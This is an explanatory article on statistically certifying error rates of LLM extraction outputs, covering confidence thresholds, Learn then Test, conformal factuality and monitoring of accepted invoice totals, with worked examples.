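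Goh and Mueller tested the method on outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on financial news, personal data, insurance claims and data tables. They report that it beat both scoring all the fields in one call and scoring each field in a separate call. For whole documents, it had the highest AUROC on every dataset, ahead of average token probability where that was available. Both work for Cleanlab, which developed the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. They designed the scores to detect errors rather than to be calibrated.

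A customer also has to decide whether to score fields or whole documents. On the personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right, because each output had 56 fields. An ordinary mean of the field scores would hide the few low ones, so CONSTRUCT combines them into a document score with a harmonic mean, which gives low values much more weight. For the four scores in the invoice example, the ordinary mean is 0.54 and the harmonic mean is about 0.10.

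## Choosing a confidence threshold and stating its error rate

A company can use imperfect confidence scores by accepting only outputs that score above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. With a threshold, the vendor's claim changes from "rarely wrong" to "rarely wrong among accepted outputs", which is a weaker claim, especially if the system accepts few outputs.

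*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calls a guarantee on the error rate alone "vacuously safe" if the system meets it by abstaining on nearly everything. The claim therefore has to state both the error rate and the coverage.

If confidence scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.95 gives an error rate below 5% among accepted outputs, because their scores run from 0.95 to 1. If the scores are overconfident, the error rate may be higher. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reliable ranking does not by itself control the error rate among accepted answers. The ranking does determine how much a stricter threshold helps. When Zollo and colleagues used stated confidence to decide which answers to keep, accuracy stopped improving once the system was abstaining on about half the questions.

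### Choose, freeze, test

Suppose the company wants to accept invoice totals automatically, with fewer than 1% of them wrong. It draws two random samples of 1,000 invoices and has people check the totals. On the first sample, it compares several thresholds:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 390 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 510 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 590 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 13 | 1.7% |

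The company picks 0.95, which has the highest coverage of the thresholds with an error rate under 1%. It then freezes the threshold, model, prompt, schema and scoring method. The 0.7% error rate is not good evidence for the claim, because the company chose this threshold partly for its low error rate on these invoices.

On the second sample, the system accepts 600 totals and gets 3 of them wrong, an observed error rate of 0.5%. The upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing three or fewer errors falls to 5%:

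```
sum over i = 0 to 3 of  C(600, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(600 − i)  =  0.05
p ≈ 1.3%
```

C(600, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from 600. The number of accepted outputs is random, but *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that the bound still holds.

The test therefore hasn't established "under 1%". The company can instead report:

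> At a threshold of 0.95, the system accepts 60% of invoice totals without review. With 95% confidence, no more than 1.3% of the accepted totals are wrong.

The three errors are also 0.3% of all 1,000 invoices, but that figure would mislead a customer who wants to know how far to trust an accepted total.

A sample of 600 accepted totals can establish an error rate "under 1%" only if it contains at most one error. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would meet that limit only 20% of the time. With 2,000 accepted totals, the limit would be 12 errors, and the same system would meet it 79% of the time. At 60% coverage, getting 2,000 accepted totals takes about 3,300 invoices, but people need to grade only the accepted totals. Measuring coverage requires no grading, so the company can calculate it from every invoice in its log.

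### Trying many thresholds

The result is biased if the company tries several thresholds on the second sample and reports the one that does best. Suppose it tries ten, which accept 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 totals, and the true error rate is exactly 1% at each. A single threshold chosen beforehand would pass a test for "under 1%" at most 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 10%, and trying more thresholds raises it.

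Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, showed how to search for a threshold and still keep a valid guarantee. Their method starts by assuming that every threshold's error rate is above the target. For each threshold, it then calculates a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing so few errors if the error rate were exactly at the target. A small enough p-value certifies the threshold. These could be the results for the company's second sample, with a target of 1%:

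| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.97 | 500 | 1 | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 | 15.0% |

The simplest way to account for testing several thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each p-value would have to be below 1.7%, and none of them is.

Fixed-sequence testing works better here. The company starts with the strictest threshold, moves down the list and stops at the first p-value above 5%. Thresholds 0.99 and 0.97 pass and 0.95 fails, so the company can claim an error rate under 1% at a threshold of 0.97, with 50% coverage. It doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

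The company has to fix the list of thresholds and their order before looking at the results. If it tests 0.95 alone, fails and then tries 0.97, it gets a second chance to pass. If the list starts with a threshold that accepts only 100 totals, the procedure will stop there and certify nothing, because the p-value is 37% even with no errors.

The Bonferroni correction requires more accepted answers when the company tries more thresholds. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates the minimum number a threshold needs when there are ten to choose from and the required confidence is 90%. Even if every accepted answer is right, the minimum is 13 for an error target of 30% and 44 for a target of 10%. The same calculation gives 459 for a 1% target.

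Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the Bonferroni correction with choosing thresholds on one sample and testing them on another. Their system accepts an answer to a mathematics problem when enough of the model's attempts lead to answers that the proof checker Lean can verify. They had 125 combinations of thresholds, a target error rate of 15% and 151 problems for the test. Over 20 random splits of the data, the two-sample method certified a combination in 12 splits and the Bonferroni correction in none.

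The Bonferroni correction probably could not have succeeded, because with 125 combinations it needs at least 49 accepted answers, and the system accepted roughly 32 of 151 problems (about 21%). A better program for translating answers into Lean raised the share of accepted problems to about 48%, and the correction then succeeded in 17 of the 20 splits.

### How many invoice fields pass

Jin and colleagues, the team at the bank OCBC, applied Learn then Test to their combined score for invoice fields. These are the shares of fields on real invoices that the system could accept at three error targets:

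| Score | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| Combined score, using two models | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |

A clerk relying on stated confidence would still have to check nearly every field. The combined score does well, considering that each model got only a little over half the fields right. Even with a perfect ranking, no more than 60% of either model's outputs could have been accepted at the 10% error target. A company that pays invoices automatically would probably want an error rate far below 5%, and the paper gives no results for targets that strict.

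### Conformal factuality

Long answers present a different problem, because rejecting a whole answer over one doubtful statement wastes the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful statements instead, using a cutoff that limits the chance that any false statement remains. The method has four steps:

1. Collect answers to n questions, split each into statements, score every statement and have people mark the false ones.
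2. Find each answer's safe cutoff, which is the highest score of any false statement in it. Keeping only the statements that score above this cutoff leaves nothing false.
3. Sort the n safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and take number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted chance of failure.
4. In each new answer, delete every statement that does not score above the chosen cutoff, and merge the rest into a shorter answer.

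Suppose a legal answer makes three statements, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the last is false. Its safe cutoff is 0.6. With 99 graded answers and α = 10%, the company uses the 90th lowest safe cutoff, say 0.85. The method would then delete the false statement from this answer, and also the true one that scored 0.8.

If the new answer is like the 99 graded ones, its safe cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of their cutoffs, and in that case the method removes every false statement. This guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, but poor scores make the method delete more true statements.

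Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now a very old model, with 50 questions for each of three tasks. They scored each statement by how often it recurred in five further answers to the same question. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with nothing false from about 25% to 80%, but removed about half the statements. One answer described four people called John Estes, and the filtered version kept only the blues guitarist. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points with a quarter of the statements removed. For mathematics solutions, it rose by a similar amount with only about 10% removed.

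### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that the graded cases and the future ones were equally likely to come in any order. A random sample of October's invoices is exchangeable with the rest of October's, but may not be with November's if the company takes on new suppliers.

The 90% is also an average over all the samples the company might have graded, and the one it does grade may produce a threshold that is too low. With 99 graded answers, the true success rate typically varies by about three percentage points between samples. Mohri and Hashimoto found a standard deviation of about nine points when they calibrated on 25 answers and tested on another 25, though the small test sets account for part of that. Learn then Test is stricter in this respect because it limits the chance that the company's sample produces a bad threshold.

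The guarantee is also an average over cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a single cutoff on questions about inventions and landmarks. That cutoff met the target for the two topics together but not for each separately. The paper's own method, which adapts the cutoff to the question, came closer to the target on each topic. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual prompt without strong assumptions.

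A more modest aim is to guarantee the error rate within groups. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, set a separate cutoff for each group, such as a type of medical question. They report keeping substantially more true statements than earlier methods, partly because they combine scores from several models. Each group needs its own graded answers, so a company with 20 small groups may not have enough answers in each. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the original method to chains of reasoning, where deleting one step can leave a later step without support.

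### Empty answers and changed conditions

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct because it contains nothing false. Suppose 90 of 100 answers count as correct, meeting a 90% target, but 40 of them are empty. Then only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 83%, are free of false statements. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the success rate among them (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026). They found that strict targets often left too little text to be useful, even though the models had reference documents.

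They also tested what happens when the graded answers differ from the new ones. Calibrating on statements from GPT-4 and then filtering another model's answers could push the success rate below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The success rate also dropped sharply when they replaced some true statements in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false statements to the calibration set restored it, but filtering then left far more answers empty.

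Even changing a model's settings can break a guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied a related method for multiple-choice questions, which returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. They kept the same questions and eight small models, and changed only the models' numerical precision and temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability.

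For one fixed setting, the sets included the right option 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same setting, but 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst when it used other settings. The paper calls this share coverage, but it is not the share of questions answered. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. A company that moves to a cheaper, lower-precision version of its model should therefore calibrate again.

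Statistical corrections for changing inputs exist, but they can eliminate most of the coverage. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 situations in which the inputs changed after calibration and the system had to meet both an error limit and a minimum coverage. Uncorrected thresholds clearly broke these limits in 662 of them. A method that used the exact change in the inputs certified a threshold in 583 situations, and one that had to estimate the change certified a threshold in only 8. Neither certified a threshold that broke the limits. On real data, moving from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, the method that estimated the change certified no threshold.

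### From fields to whole records

A low error rate per field can still mean many faulty records. Suppose a record has 20 fields, each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct records is:

```
0.99^20 = 82%
```

Each field is wrong in at most 1% of records, so errors in 20 fields can affect at most 20% of records. At least 80% are therefore fully correct, however the errors are related. If all the errors fall in the same records, at least 99% are fully correct. Real errors usually fall between these extremes. In Goh and Mueller's test on personal data, GPT-5 got 46% of its 56-field records fully correct. If the errors had been independent at the same rate per field, about 30% would have been fully correct.

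The 80% minimum applies only if the 99% was measured on fields in fully accepted records. A vendor may have measured it on accepted fields from all records, including those that went to a clerk because another field had a low score. The fields in fully accepted records could have a different error rate.

If the company wants at most 1% of accepted records to contain an error, it is more practical to check whole records than individual fields. By the zero-error rule for audits, 299 accepted records without an error support the 1% claim directly. The company could instead require an error rate of at most 0.05% for each of the 20 fields, but supporting that rate would take about 6,000 accepted fields without an error, each from a different document if they are to count as independent. The 299 records contain 5,980 fields, so grading them takes about as long, but the company needs far fewer documents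 and no assumption about how errors cluster within a record.

To set a threshold for records, the company first combines the field scores into one. Two simple choices are the lowest score and the product of all the scores, and they can rank records differently:

| Record with 20 fields | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All fields at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 19 fields at 0.999 and one at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

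The product of the field scores is the chance that the whole record is right if the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. The lowest field score can be useful for ranking records without either condition, but it ignores the number of doubtful fields. The company can try both methods on its first sample and choose the better one and its threshold. It then tests that method and threshold, unchanged, on the second sample, counting a record as wrong if any field is wrong.

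Coverage usually falls when the unit is a whole record. If a record has 20 fields, each with a 95% chance of passing its threshold, and the scores are independent, all 20 pass in 36% of records. The company can raise coverage by leaving out fields it doesn't need for payment, such as the supplier's fax number.

Another way is to use conformal factuality and treat each field as a statement. An invoice's safe cutoff is the highest score among its wrong fields. With 99 graded invoices and a 90% target, the company accepts only the fields that score above the 90th lowest safe cutoff, and a clerk fills in the rest. On average, at most 10% of invoices will then have a wrong value among their accepted fields. The clerk looks at more invoices, but only at a few fields on each.

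### Checking accepted outputs

After the system goes live, clerks see only the outputs it rejects, so a wrong total among the accepted ones may go unnoticed until a supplier complains. If the company receives 10,000 invoices a month and 0.5% of accepted totals are wrong, it records about 30 wrong totals every month. A change in the inputs or the model could raise that number without lowering any confidence scores.

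The company therefore has to keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs. It should draw its weekly sample of 75 invoices from those with accepted totals, because a sample of 75 from the whole log would include only about 45 such invoices. Jin and colleagues note that banks must check samples of automatically approved items anyway, and that these checks supply new graded examples for updating the scores and thresholds.

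Coverage is worth monitoring between checks because measuring it doesn't require reviewing outputs for errors. If it jumps from 60% to 75% within a week, the invoices or the scores have changed, and the old error rate may no longer apply. Stable coverage is less informative, since a model can start making new mistakes with the same confidence as before.

The clerks' corrections can also show whether the threshold is too strict. If the clerks find that nearly all the totals scored between 0.90 and 0.95 are right, the company could accept those too, but it would need to test the lower threshold on a fresh sample.
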